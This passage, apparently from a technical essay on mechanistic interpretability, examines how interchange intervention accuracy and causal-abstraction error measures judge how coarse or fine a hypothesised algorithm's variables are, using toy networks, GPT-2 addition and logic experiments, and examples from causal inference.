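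Swapping more parts at once doesn't distinguish the three versions either. If the researcher takes h₁ and h₂ from one source and h₃ and h₄ from another, all three versions predict the answer correctly for all 4,096 combinations of a base and two sources.

### Exact abstraction and output-only scores

Exact abstraction separates the first two candidates from the third. The two-valued version passes, as the first section showed. The three-valued version also passes, with a map that sends (0, 0) to "same", (1, 0) to "first digit larger" and (0, 1) to "second digit larger". The four-valued version fails because the pairs 0,0 and 1,1 both produce the activations (0, 0), so the map would have to send one state of the network to two different values.

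Under the formal definition, an algorithm with no valid alignment can't have a perfect IIA, because the definition draws interventions only from those that the alignment can translate. It can have one in practice because researchers usually calculate IIA over pairs of inputs. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026), for example, defines IIA as the share of input pairs for which the network's answer after a swap matches the algorithm's, for every variable in the algorithm. To get the algorithm's answer, a researcher runs the algorithm on the source input and reads off the value of B₁. She never has to recover that value from an activation, so she may not notice that doing so is impossible.

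The table compares the three candidates with two extreme ones. The last column applies the coarseness condition, with the network's answer as the effect.

| What B₁ records | Values | Swaps that match, out of 256 | Exact abstraction? | Meets the coarseness condition? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nothing | 1 | 128 | No | Yes, because no variable is coarser |
| same / different | 2 | 256 | Yes | Yes |
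| same / first larger / second larger | 3 | 256 | Yes | No |
| the exact first pair | 4 | 256 | No | No |
| the entire input | 16 | 256 | No | No |

Neither test agrees with the last column. An algorithm that distinguishes 0,0 from 1,1 can get a perfect output-only score, even though the network discards that distinction by its first inner layer. Exact abstraction rules out that distinction but allows the one between "first digit larger" and "second digit larger", which is just as irrelevant to the answer.

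The difference comes from what the network happens to store. The first inner layer has separate units for the two kinds of mismatch, so it still holds the information about which digit was larger. If a single unit had responded with 1 to either kind, the three-valued version would also have failed exact abstraction, even though its detail would have been just as needless. A four-valued variable would pass if the researcher aligned it with the input units x₁ and x₂ instead of h₁ and h₂. Exact abstraction establishes that the network has a distinction at a given place, but showing that the distinction matters requires a separate argument.

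### Splitting a value never changes the score

The result for B₁ holds for any algorithm. Suppose we split one value of a variable into several, using any rule about the input, and every later rule gives the same result for each of the new values. The algorithm then predicts the same answer after each swap as it did before the split. The same swaps therefore match, and IIA stays exactly the same, whether it started at 100 per cent or at 72.

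In the last row of the table, an extreme case, B₁ records all four digits of the input, although x₃ and x₄ have no influence on h₁ or h₂. This algorithm has false causal connections from x₃ and x₄ to B₁, yet it still matches the network on all 256 swaps.

Muratore and Mathis (2026) make a general point about IIA in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*: the calculation uses the algorithm's answer after a swap and ignores "its variables, its mechanisms, or its causal graph". They conclude that a researcher trying to locate a variable needn't write an algorithm and can instead list the possible answers and state which of them a swap should produce.

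One of their examples is a multiple-choice question about the colour of coconuts, with four options labelled X, C, P and A. The variable of interest is the position of the correct option. The researcher lists the four labels in order and adds the rule that, after a swap, the network should choose the label at the source's position. She doesn't specify how the network finds the correct option. On a standard benchmark, this method does about as well as a search that uses answers from a complete algorithm, given the same amount of data and training. If the search needs so little of the algorithm, a high score can't confirm the rest of the algorithm.

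### Splitting a variable can lower it

Some kinds of extra detail do affect IIA. In the trained equality network from the previous section, the subspace that Geiger and colleagues found for w = x encodes whether the two objects are equal, but not which objects they are. By the argument just given, a single variable that recorded both objects exactly would also score 100 per cent at that subspace. The missing detail affects IIA only when a researcher uses separate variables for w and x and tries to swap one without the other.

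For example, suppose the researcher replaces B₁ with two variables, one that copies x₁ and one that copies x₂, and aligns them with h₁ and h₂ in the matching network. If she then swaps only h₁, the algorithm predicts an answer from the source's first digit and the base's second digit. This prediction matches the network's output in only 144 of the 256 combinations, or about 56 per cent.

No other way of dividing up the two units would give a perfect score. Whichever part she swaps, the sources 0,0 and 1,1 supply the same activation, so the network must give the same answer for both. The algorithm predicts different answers because the first digit is 0 in one source and 1 in the other, so at least one prediction must be wrong.

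An algorithm loses points in this way only if its extra detail leads to false predictions. If the network represents the finer variables separately, a finer algorithm can make many more predictions and get them all right. The language model that judged word entailment may be an example, since it represented the two words separately even though the answer depended only on the relation between them. So superfluous detail doesn't lower an algorithm's IIA if it is true of the network.

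### Too coarse, or not there at all

At the other end of the table, B₁ has only one value. It can't carry any information from the source, so the algorithm's prediction after a swap can depend only on the base. Of the 16 sources, 8 have a matching first pair and 8 have a mismatch, so for any base the network outputs "yes" after half of the swaps and "no" after the other half. Any prediction for that base is therefore right 8 times out of 16, which makes 128 out of 256 over all bases.

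The researcher can restore a perfect score by removing B₁ from the algorithm, so that the output depends directly on x₁, x₂ and B₂. No high-level variable is then aligned with h₁ and h₂, so swapping them is no longer a permitted intervention. Only the swaps of B₂ remain, and all 256 match. If she removes B₂ as well, the algorithm becomes a table that lists the correct answer for each of the 16 inputs. IIA then reduces to ordinary accuracy, which is 100 per cent.

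A one-valued variable commits the researcher to a claim that a missing variable doesn't. The one-valued B₁ implies that swapping h₁ and h₂ makes no difference to the answer, which is false for half of the swaps. An algorithm without B₁ implies nothing about these units, so it can't be wrong about them. In the terms of the first section, a value merge that goes too far lowers the score, whereas marginalisation removes the swaps that might have lowered it.

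The two extremes, the complete network and a bare table of inputs and outputs, can therefore both score perfectly. The coarseness condition doesn't favour the table, because it only compares coarser and finer versions of a variable. It doesn't determine whether the algorithm should include that variable at all.

### Can researchers supply the missing half?

A defender of IIA can reply that nobody proposes algorithms like the ones in the lower half of the table, because researchers write their hypotheses by hand and prefer simple ones. On this view, a perfect score establishes determinacy, and researchers use their own judgment to keep the algorithm suitably coarse.

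People who propose an algorithm for a task tend to look for "simple, compact, and general algorithms", and Geiger and colleagues give a reason to trust this preference. They argue that the principles that let a person describe a task briefly may be the same ones that let a learning system generalise to new cases. They cite evidence that both humans and neural networks learn in ways that favour compressed descriptions. If so, simple hypotheses are not only convenient but also more likely to be true.

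The reply describes current practice largely correctly. The hypotheses that did best in the previous section had two-valued variables, such as whether two objects are equal or whether a price is above a limit. But an algorithm that people find simple may still be too fine-grained. Suppose a network receives three digits and outputs whether their total is even. A natural hypothesis is that it adds the first two digits, adds the third to the result, and checks whether the total is even. The intermediate sum has 19 possible values, from 0 to 18, but only its parity (whether it is odd or even) affects the answer.

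Suppose the network never adds anything and stores only the parity of the first two digits. Swapping that parity from a source into a base always gives the answer that the adding algorithm predicts, so IIA is 100 per cent. The researcher would conclude that the network does arithmetic with sums, when it only tracks odd and even. Her hypothesis is too fine-grained, even though it is short, familiar and easy to state.

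Simplicity may also fail to single out one algorithm. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained a tiny network, with two inner layers of three units, to say whether exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. They tested two different algorithms and found 159 perfect alignments in total, with some for each algorithm. In larger experiments with similar networks, fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment. They report that neither simplicity nor sparsity could identify a single explanation, and that no systematic method exists for choosing which algorithms to test.

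This evidence bears only indirectly on proportionality, because the two algorithms use different logical steps and neither is simply a coarser version of the other. When one variable does result from merging values of another, as with "same" and "different" in the matching network, the merged variable is clearly the coarser one. The experiment does undermine the idea that a general preference for simplicity will reliably lead every researcher to the same algorithm. The problem would grow if a program generated the hypotheses, because nothing would keep it from using needless values unless someone wrote that requirement into it.

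Muratore and Mathis's format comes close to such a requirement. Their list has one answer for each value of the variable, and the answers must all be distinct. The three-valued B₁ doesn't fit, because "first digit larger" and "second digit larger" would need the same answer. But this would be too strict as a general test of coarseness. Suppose a network computes whether three numbers add up to more than 20. Sums of 4 and 9 for the first two numbers lead to the same answer if the third is 5, but to different answers if it is 12, so the distinction between 4 and 9 is not needless.

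A preference for simplicity can conflict with fidelity. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that follows the matching algorithm except for one pair of inputs, which it wrongly treats as a match. An algorithm that includes this exception fits the network perfectly, and by their definition it is the one the network strictly implements. But they allow that the simpler algorithm may be more explanatory, because it lets us describe the exception as an error.

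Leaving out an exception can lower an algorithm's fidelity considerably. If h₄ in the small network were stuck at 0, the network would treat 0,1 in the second pair as a match. When a researcher swaps h₁ and h₂, the ordinary algorithm would be wrong for every base with 0,1 as its second pair, a quarter of all bases. Its IIA would be 75 per cent, against 100 for the algorithm with the exception. Anyone who still preferred the ordinary algorithm would need a reason other than its score.

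The reply therefore relies on something outside the measure for the second half of proportionality. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, similarly points out that the proportionality requirement is, strictly speaking, a supplement to the interventionist theory of explanation that James Woodward set out in 2003, not part of it. In interpretability research, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) likewise treats causal abstraction as a necessary condition for a valid interpretation, which other theoretical frameworks need to complement.

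For a single variable, the supplement can be modest. If an algorithm has a perfect score over every combination of base and source, its predictions after each swap match the network's answers, so the researcher can check the coarseness condition without running the network again. She looks for two values of the variable that lead to the same answer whatever the rest of the input is. "First digit larger" and "second digit larger" are such a pair in the three-valued B₁, as are the sums 4 and 6 in the algorithm that adds digits. She can merge any such pair and keep the perfect score. If there are none, the variable meets the coarseness condition.

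## How much fidelity is lost when variables are made coarser?

Merging values that always lead to the same answer costs no fidelity. Many useful simplifications also merge values whose effects differ slightly. For example, Krzysztof Chalupka and colleagues summarised maps of wind and sea temperature over the equatorial Pacific in a few large-scale states, one of which corresponds to El Niño. Their coarse model predicted the effects of wind on temperature only approximately. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) discuss this case in *Approximate Causal Abstraction* and argue that high-level models in science are generally approximate.

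A researcher who accepts some error in exchange for a simpler algorithm has to measure the error and then decide how much of it the simplicity justifies. Several good measures of the error exist, but none of them determines how much to accept.

### Three choices behind an error score

Geiger and colleagues define approximate abstraction as a recipe with three ingredients, which the researcher chooses:

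- a function Sim that compares two states of the algorithm and returns a number
- a probability distribution P over interventions
- a statistic, such as the average, that turns all the comparisons into one score

As a formula,

score = Stat[ Sim( τ(Run(L, i)), Run(H, ω(i)) ) ], with i drawn from P.

Sim compares the two states produced by the two routes in the definition of exact abstraction. IIA is the special case in which Sim is 1 when the outputs match and 0 when they don't, and the statistic is the average. If Sim measures distance instead, a small error counts less than a large one, and lower scores are better.

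### Rounding numbers down to tens

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the recipe with addition. The detailed model adds two whole numbers. The coarse model adds only multiples of ten, and the alignment rounds every number down to a multiple of ten. With 14 and 23, the detailed model gives 37, which rounds to 30, and the coarse model gives 10 + 20 = 30. With 17 and 25, the detailed model gives 42, which rounds to 40, but the coarse model still gives 30.

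The two routes differ by 10 when the last digits add up to ten or more, and agree otherwise. If all 100 pairs of last digits are equally likely, the routes differ for 45 of them, so the expected error is 0.45 × 10 = 4.5.

The same reasoning works for bins of any width w. (The 4.5 is a published figure. The other figures for addition, and the small calculations in the rest of this section, are constructed illustrations.) Of the w² pairs of remainders, w(w − 1)/2 add up to w or more, so

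- the expected error is w × (w − 1)/(2w) = (w − 1)/2
- the share of exact matches is 1 − (w − 1)/(2w) = (w + 1)/(2w)

| Width of bins | Expected error | Exact matches | Worst-case error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 75% | 2 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 55% | 10 |
| 100 | 49.5 | 50.5% | 100 |

The amount of fidelity we lose with coarser bins depends heavily on the measure. Going from bins of 10 to bins of 100 makes the expected error eleven times as large, but it lowers the share of exact matches by less than five percentage points.

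A better rule for the coarse model would not reduce the error. Given only the rounded values 10 and 20, the rounded sum is 30 in 55 per cent of cases and 40 in the rest, so 30 is the best guess. The value 10 covers both 11 and 17, which give different rounded sums when the other number is 25. The coarse variable therefore fails determinacy, and the expected error measures by how much.

The width of the bins doesn't determine the loss either. If the researcher rounds to the nearest ten instead of rounding down, the bins are just as wide, but exact matches rise to 75 per cent and the expected error falls to 2.5. If she keeps only the last digit of each number, she has just ten values but loses no fidelity, because the last digits of two numbers determine the last digit of their sum. Coarsening reduces fidelity only when it merges states that differ in their effect on something the coarse model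 still describes.

### Average error and worst-case error

Beckers and colleagues take the maximum where IIA takes an average. In its simplest form, their error is

α = the largest distance between τ(Run(L, i)) and Run(H, ω(i)) over all allowed interventions and background conditions.

α is provably zero exactly when the abstraction is exact. In the addition example, α equals w for every width w above 1, no matter how rarely the last digits carry over.

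A worst-case error of α supports a graded form of determinacy. The algorithm makes one prediction for all states that share a value, and each state's true effect lies within α of that prediction, so any two of those effects lie within 2α of each other. A small α therefore rules out large exceptions but allows a small discrepancy everywhere. The earlier bound for IIA differs because a high IIA still allows a few exceptions of any size.

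A researcher's choice between the two should depend on her reasons for simplifying. Beckers and colleagues observe that the purpose of an abstraction is often to leave out rare cases. Someone who sets a room to 70°F doesn't consider the possibility of superheating one corner and freezing the rest so that the average comes out right. A strict worst-case measure would include that possibility, so Beckers and colleagues also define a version that averages over the different ways of carrying out a high-level intervention, weighted by how likely each way is, and then takes the worst high-level intervention. Another version gives the probability that the error exceeds a chosen size. Both the weights and the choice of which interventions to count matter a great deal.

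They do not specify which distance measure to use. If a model predicts both height and gender, one researcher may care only about height and give errors about gender a weight of zero, while another does the opposite. The same coarse model can then be a good approximation for one researcher and a poor one for the other.

### Errors that build up over several steps

People often simplify a model in stages, and they want a guarantee that several small errors can't combine into a huge one. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, show that Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a common measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, gives no such guarantee.

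In their example, two air conditioners affect a room's temperature. The first simplification removes one unit's influence, and the second removes the other's. With both units at their highest setting, the two steps have divergences of 0.22 and 0.39, but the divergence between the original model and the final one is 1.52. The original model gives a 39 per cent chance of a temperature above the lowest reading, and the final model gives 0.01 per cent. In their own framework, the overall error cannot exceed the sum of the errors of the steps. Here the steps have errors of 0.20 and 0.22, and the overall error is 0.37.

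Later work in the same framework uses the Jensen–Shannon distance. For distributions p and q with midpoint m = (p + q)/2, it is

√( ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m) ).

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and about 0.83 when they have no outcome in common, if one uses natural logarithms.

Rischel and Weichwald prefer an information-theoretic error to one based on a distance the researcher chooses, for two reasons. She can't choose a distance between high-level states until she has settled on the high-level variables, which are what she wants to evaluate. She must also know what the model is for, and if she knows that, she can skip the comparison and test how well the model serves that purpose.

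The Jensen–Shannon distance avoids arbitrary judgements about which errors are large, but it can't distinguish large errors from small ones when the system has no randomness, as with most trained networks. Each route then leads to a single outcome, so the distance is 0 if the outcomes agree and 0.83 if they don't. In the addition example, the worst-case value is 0.83 for every bin width above 1, so bins of 2 score the same as bins of 1,000.

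### A penalty for lost information

All these measures quantify error, but minimising it does not identify a good level of description. Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2022) point out in *Towards Computing an Optimal Abstraction for Structural Causal Models* that an unchanged copy of the detailed model has no error, and neither does a model in which every variable has a single value.

Addition shows how the second case arises. Suppose both numbers lie between 0 and 999. With bins of 1,000, the expected error is 499.5. With bins of 2,000, every number and every sum rounds down to 0, so the coarse model is always right. The error grows as the bins get wider, then drops to zero when they are too wide to distinguish any of the values.

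Zennaro and colleagues therefore minimise a sum,

e + λi,

where e is the abstraction error, i is the information lost and λ sets how much the loss matters. To calculate i, they try to reconstruct the detailed model's probabilities from the coarse model, spreading the probability of each coarse value evenly over the states it covers. The Jensen–Shannon distance between the original and the reconstruction is the loss.

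Their example has three yes-or-no variables for environmental stress, smoking and cancer. Dropping environmental stress leaves the effect of smoking intact, with a 12 per cent risk of cancer for non-smokers and 62 per cent for smokers, so e is 0. But the reconstruction involves guessing the level of stress, and i is about 0.44.

The penalty prevents the collapse to a single value but does not discourage needless detail. The unchanged copy has no error and no loss, so its total is 0 for every λ, and no model can score lower when λ is positive.

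The penalty can count against a proportional variable. In the small matching network, B₁ still has the values (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) after units are merged. Merging the last two values into "different" keeps the error at 0. But when the first pair is 1, 0, the original always has (1, 0), while the reconstruction gives (1, 0) and (0, 1) equal probability. The resulting loss is about 0.33. For any positive λ, the three-valued variable therefore scores better than the two-valued one, although the extra value makes no difference to the answer.

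A negative λ would reward the loss of information, but this would favour the collapse, which loses information without incurring any error to offset the reward.

### Four measures and what they penalise

In a later paper, *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023) include information loss in the error measure itself. A researcher can translate a detailed state into a coarse one, or spread a coarse value evenly over the detailed states that correspond to it. She can therefore intervene at either level and compare the effects at either level, which gives four measures.

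The table applies them to the merge just described, with the two kinds of mismatch as separate values of B₁ or as one.

| Measure | Intervention starts at | Effects compared at | Separate values | One value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interventional consistency (IC) | detailed level | coarse level | 0 | 0 |
| Interventional information loss (IIL) | detailed level | detailed level | 0 | 0.46 |
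| Interventional superresolution information loss (ISIL) | coarse level | coarse level | 0 | 0 |
| Interventional superresolution consistency (ISC) | coarse level | detailed level | 0 | 0.46 |

The merge worsens the IIL and ISC scores because we can't recover which digit was larger from "different". It doesn't change the IC and ISIL scores. None of the four scores is better for the coarser version, which the paper's general results explain, since all four measures are zero when the abstracted model is identical to the original.

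The measures differ at the other extreme. The paper compares a two-variable model of smoking and health, which has an IC error of about 0.385, with a single-valued model, which has an IC error of 0 and carries no information. It lists this zero as a property of IC only, but in its own ordering of the measures ISIL never exceeds IC, so ISIL must be zero there too. Only the two measures that compare effects at the detailed level can penalise a complete collapse.

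Zennaro and colleagues recommend choosing a measure to suit the task, and a simulation supports this. When they selected an abstraction by IC, the detailed and coarse models put the same share of smokers, about 80 per cent, in one health category. When they selected one by IIL, the shares were 68 and 80 per cent. But the IIL abstraction did better when they fed the results back into the detailed model to predict car accidents. The correct probability for smokers was 0.77, and the IIL abstraction gave 0.68 while the IC abstraction gave 0.34.

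More recent measures keep the same basic form. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) uses the largest distance between the two routes, and *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) combines discrepancies across environments as well as interventions. Both measures are zero if the coarse model is a copy of the detailed one.

### Adding three numbers in GPT-2

The conflict between error and content also appears in trained language models. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers, to add three numbers X, Y and Z between 1 and 10. The model learned to do this without mistakes. They tested seven simple algorithms at each layer, each with one intermediate variable that holds one of the three numbers, the sum of two of them, or the sum of all three. They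 used distributed alignment search to look for each variable in a 256-dimensional subspace.

| Intermediate variable | Layers 1 to 4 | Between layers 4 and 11 | Layer 11 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X, Y or Z alone | high IIA | partial, with Z the best of the three | not found |
| X + Y, Y + Z or X + Z | partial at best | partial, with X + Y the best of the three | not found |
| X + Y + Z | perfect | perfect | perfect |

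In the early layers the network holds the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 it has added them all. In the layers between, no algorithm with real internal steps fits well. X + Y probably fits better than the other pairs because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so when it reaches Y it has already processed X but not Z.

The algorithm in the last row scores perfectly in every layer, even those where the network has not added anything yet. Its intermediate variable is the complete sum, which it repeats as its output, so it predicts that a swap will always produce the source's answer. For this prediction to hold, the search only has to find a subspace that carries everything relevant about the source, and a subspace holding the three separate numbers works as well as one holding their total. Pîslar and colleagues call this algorithm the trivial model because it fits perfectly and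 leaves the network a black box.

The total can be anything from 3 to 30, each total leads to a different answer, and merging any two would lower the score. The variable meets both of Fang and Zhang's conditions as a cause of the answer. It is trivial because it doesn't represent the steps in between, not because it has too many values.

### Trading fidelity against the share of inputs explained

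Pîslar and colleagues ask what to make of an algorithm for which 70 per cent of swaps succeed. It might be mostly right, or it might be thoroughly misleading. Their answer is to let different algorithms cover different inputs. A combined model might add X and Y first when X is small, add Y and Z first when X is of medium size, and fall back on the trivial model for the rest. They define the strength of such a hypothesis as

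strength = 1 − (inputs left to the trivial model) / (all inputs).

To build one, they compute how well each algorithm predicts the swaps between every pair of inputs. A program then starts with the inputs on which an algorithm does best and adds more until the algorithm's IIA on the group would fall below a chosen threshold. It repeats this with the remaining algorithms and inputs. Lowering the threshold lets the algorithms cover more inputs, which increases strength but reduces fidelity.

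At high thresholds, the combinations cover more inputs than any of their parts. On a second task, evaluating short logical expressions, single algorithms covered at most half of the 64 inputs when the researchers required perfect fidelity, while one combination covered 75 per cent and another 88 per cent. When they accepted an IIA of 0.8, single and combined algorithms all covered every input. Both tasks are small by design, so we don't yet know how well the method works on a large model doing a less tidy task.

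This trade-off is closer than the information penalty to one that researchers face in practice, because it penalises retreating to an empty hypothesis. But strength is measured by counting inputs, not by how detailed the hypothesis is, so splitting a value needlessly doesn't change strength, just as it doesn't change IIA.

The combined model also contains more rules than any of its parts, and the method does not penalise the extra rules. Each threshold applies to swaps within a group of inputs, so smaller groups make the test easier. With one input per group, every swap would replace an activation with itself. The short list of candidate algorithms, which the researchers wrote themselves, prevents this in the experiments.

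### Finding out where a coarse variable fails

In a follow-up, *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li Puyin, Jiyuan Tan and colleagues use the pattern of errors to improve a coarse hypothesis. They trained GPT-2 small to compute (o₁ and o₂) or o₃, where each o is a true-or-false comparison. They started with the coarsest hypothesis, a single variable for the final answer, and found a place midway through the network where it had an IIA of about 0.78.

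They first excluded inputs that the network got wrong, so that its ordinary mistakes wouldn't count against the hypothesis. Then they grouped inputs that could be swapped with one another successfully. The groups turned out to depend on whether "o₁ and o₂" was true. The coarse variable worked well within each group but badly between groups.

Such a score can arise if this part of the network carries only o₃. After a swap, the network combines the source's o₃ with the base's value of "o₁ and o₂", whereas the hypothesis predicts the source's answer. The network's output differs from that prediction only when the source's o₃ is false and "o₁ and o₂" differs between source and base. If each comparison is true half the time, this happens in ½ × ⅜ of swaps, or about 19 per cent, so the IIA would be about 81 per cent. A variable that stands only for o₃ can therefore score about as well as a slightly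 noisy variable for the answer.

The researchers added "o₁ and o₂" to the hypothesis as a new variable, repeated the diagnosis and found that o₁ was the next missing piece. Eventually they recovered the full structure of the computation. Their procedure tends to keep out needless detail because they start with a coarse hypothesis and add a distinction only after its absence has caused errors. If they had started with a hypothesis that was too fine but perfectly faithful, they would have had no errors to examine and no reason to simplify it.

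### What could set the exchange rate?

To trade grain against error, a researcher needs to say how much error one fewer value is worth. Suppose she predicts the exact sum of two numbers between 0 and 999 after putting each into a bin of width w. If she guesses the middle of the possible range, her average error is (w² − 1)/(3w). Now let each value of the coarse variable cost c. With 1,000/w bins, the total to minimise is

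(w² − 1)/(3w) + 1,000c/w.

Among bins that divide the range evenly, the best width is 10 with a penalty of 0.05 per value and 40 with a penalty of 0.5. Each width is correct for its penalty, but nothing about addition determines which penalty to use.

The calculation also depends on measuring the error against the exact sum. If the sum were rounded along with the numbers, bins of 2,000 would give no error with a single value, so they would score best under any positive penalty for detail. Such a penalty only works if the researcher first fixes what she wants to explain. Proportionality already requires this, since a cause is always proportional to some particular effect.

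The researcher's purpose could determine how much detail a model should keep. Rischel and Weichwald mention the option of judging a model by the actions it recommends, in which case extra detail is worth having only if it leads to better decisions. This settles the question for a doctor or an engineer with a known task, but not for someone who just wants to understand a network.

Another candidate is description length, which would put detail and error in the same units. But it also depends on the language used for the description. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) defines faithfulness relative to a metric that reflects the interpreter's interests, and calls complexity "inherently more elusive" because it depends on the interpreter's frame of reference.

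She could also fix a tolerance for error and choose the coarsest variable that stays within it, instead of weighing lost fidelity against coarseness. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* includes such a tolerance in its definition of an interpretation. The tolerance, η, is the largest error the interpretation may make, and the definition doesn't add a preference for coarseness.

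If the preference is added, an approximate version of proportionality may have no unique answer, even after everyone has agreed on the tolerance. For example, if three states have effects of 0, 1 and 2, and two states may share a value when their effects differ by at most 1, she can merge the first two or the last two, but not all three. Both groupings have two values, and neither is coarser than the other. Exact determinacy always gives a single coarsest grouping, because states with the same effect form separate classes. When effects only need to be nearly the same, the possible groups can overlap, as they do here at the middle state.

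### Can a slightly wrong algorithm explain better?

Beckers and colleagues give the example of the ideal gas law, which is inaccurate for real gases but still extremely useful for understanding and controlling them. An exact account of every molecule would answer more questions correctly, but hardly anyone could use it.

The case is harder when the exact alternative is only a little more complicated, as in the earlier example of the matching algorithm with one exception. Geiger and colleagues, in their paper with Harding, hold that explaining something involves answering questions about what would have happened if things had been different. By that standard, the algorithm with the exception has an advantage because it answers every such question correctly. But the simple algorithm is better at showing what the many ordinary cases have in common.

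The pattern of errors should influence the choice. With unit h₄ stuck at 0, every error of the simple algorithm falls on a base input whose second pair is 0, 1. A researcher can give the simple algorithm, add one sentence about the fault and lose nothing. If the same number of errors were spread across inputs with no pattern she could describe, she would have much less reason to think that the network follows the simple algorithm at all. IIA would be the same in both cases, so she has to look at which swaps failed to tell them apart.

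## How does the choice of interventions affect the verdict on a coarse variable?

The pattern of failed swaps depends partly on which swaps the researcher makes. To make a target red, she has to use a particular shade, and if different shades have different effects, her choice affects whether "red" looks like a good description of the cause.

### Ambiguous interventions

Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, call a manipulation ambiguous when its target value does not determine the state of the underlying causes. In their hypothetical example, total cholesterol combines HDL, which tends to prevent heart disease, and LDL, which tends to cause it.

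| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Risk of heart disease |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| low | low | low | 0.4 |
| high | low | medium | 0.1 |
| low | high | medium | 0.8 |
| high | high | high | 0.3 |

Suppose a doctor wants to know what will happen if she brings a patient's total to medium. Spirtes and Scheines consider four possible answers: giving both possible risks, 0.1 and 0.8; averaging them, using an estimate of how likely each combination is; saying that the effect can't be determined; or giving one of the two figures without a warning, which would be misleading. They point out that a randomised trial would produce the misleading kind of answer, because its results would not show that they depended on how the treatment changed the total.

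The average has a problem of its own. In their example, 20 per cent of people have high HDL and 40 per cent have high LDL, independently of each other. About 73 per cent of those with a medium total therefore have the harmful combination, and the average risk in this group is about 0.61. But neither way of bringing about a medium total gives a risk of 0.61. (This average is a constructed calculation, as are the small networks below and the figures for them.)

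In a second version of the example, both combinations with a medium total carry a risk of 0.3. Although the manipulation is still ambiguous, its effect on heart disease is now determinate, but its effect on another disease that depends on HDL alone is indeterminate.

Determinacy of this kind looks like a coincidence, because it requires two separately specified risks to be equal. Faithfulness, a common assumption in causal inference, rules out such coincidences, and Spirtes and Scheines have to relax it to allow for determinate effects. The coincidence is less surprising in a trained network, because training rewards the same answer for every input of a given kind.

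### Averaging over the realisations

Xia and Bareinboim (2025) develop the averaging answer into a general method in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*. They observe that most definitions of abstraction forbid merging values with different downstream effects, although methods that compress data routinely merge such values. To allow such merging, they treat an intervention on a coarse variable as a random choice among the finer interventions it covers.

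Let c be the coarse value, x a finer value that falls under it, and z the state of the variable's own causes. In the simplest case, with no hidden common causes, setting the variable to c means setting it to x with probability

P(x | c, z),

which is how often x is the finer value when c and z hold.

They illustrate this with two insurance companies that offer three plans. Plans 1 and 2 are cheap, and plan 3 is expensive.

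| | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that the insurer approves a claim | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Share of plans at the first company | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Share of plans at the second company | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

A data scientist merges plans 1 and 2 into "cheap" and asks how a cheap plan affects approval. At the first company, 80 per cent of cheap plans are plan 1, so the chance of approval is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. At the second company, it is 0.26. If each company has half the customers, as the model specifies, the overall chance is 0.50. The paper's own total, 0.596, uses shares of 70 and 30 per cent instead, so the answer also depends on each company's share of the customers.

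The merge also leaves the coarse variable with fewer values but makes the model around it more complicated. In the detailed model, the company affects approval only through the plan. In the coarse model, two customers with cheap plans have different chances of approval at different companies, so Xia and Bareinboim add a direct link from company to approval.

They prove that a coarse model constructed in this way agrees with the detailed one on every probability that the coarse variables can express. This holds for any merge, even one that lumps all three plans together, so agreement between the models is no longer evidence of determinacy. The proportional variable for claim approval would group plan 1 with plan 3, since both have a 0.9 chance of approval, but the cheap / expensive variable passes the same consistency test.

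Interchange interventions involve a similar choice, though researchers rarely describe it that way. When a researcher draws bases and sources independently, the sources determine how often each realisation of a value comes up, whatever the base is. Xia and Bareinboim's weights can instead vary with the variable's causes in each case, so the two procedures can give opposite verdicts on the same variable.

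### A network with a context bit

Suppose a network receives a colour and a context bit. It pecks if the colour is scarlet, whatever the bit, and pecks for other shades of red only if the bit is 0. It has five inputs.

| Colour | Bit | Does it peck? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| scarlet | 0 | Yes |
| crimson | 0 | Yes |
| cyan | 0 | No |
| scarlet | 1 | Yes |
| cyan | 1 | No |

A researcher proposes that the network pecks whenever the colour is red. Her algorithm is right on all five inputs. She then takes the colour from each source and puts it into each base, leaving the base's bit unchanged. The network and the algorithm agree on 23 of the 25 combinations, an IIA of 92 per cent. Both mismatches occur when she puts crimson into a base whose bit is 1, where the algorithm predicts a peck but the network doesn't peck.

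The errors come from treating scarlet and crimson as one value, so a different rule for the same variable wouldn't reduce them, even if it also used the bit. When the bit is 1 and the source is red, the shade is scarlet in two cases out of three, so "peck" is already the best prediction.

Now suppose the researcher allows swaps only between inputs with the same bit. The three inputs with bit 0 give nine combinations, the two with bit 1 give four, and all 13 match. The match rate for the red / not red variable has risen from 92 to 100 per cent without any change to the network or the algorithm.

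Alternatively, she can keep all 25 combinations and separate scarlet from crimson. If the new algorithm also reads the bit, it can predict that crimson leads to a peck only when the bit is 0, and it then matches the network on all 25 combinations.

The perfect score on same-bit swaps is weaker evidence of determinacy than it seems. Only two of the 13 swaps exchange scarlet and crimson, and in both swaps the bit is 0. When the bit is 1, scarlet is the only shade of red among the inputs, so the test can't compare it with another realisation of red.

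The proportional variable also changes with the context. It is red / not red when the bit is fixed at 0, and scarlet / not scarlet when the bit is fixed at 1. If the bit varies as it does in the five inputs, the chance of a peck is 1 for scarlet, 0.6 for crimson and 0 for cyan, so the variable needs a separate value for each colour.

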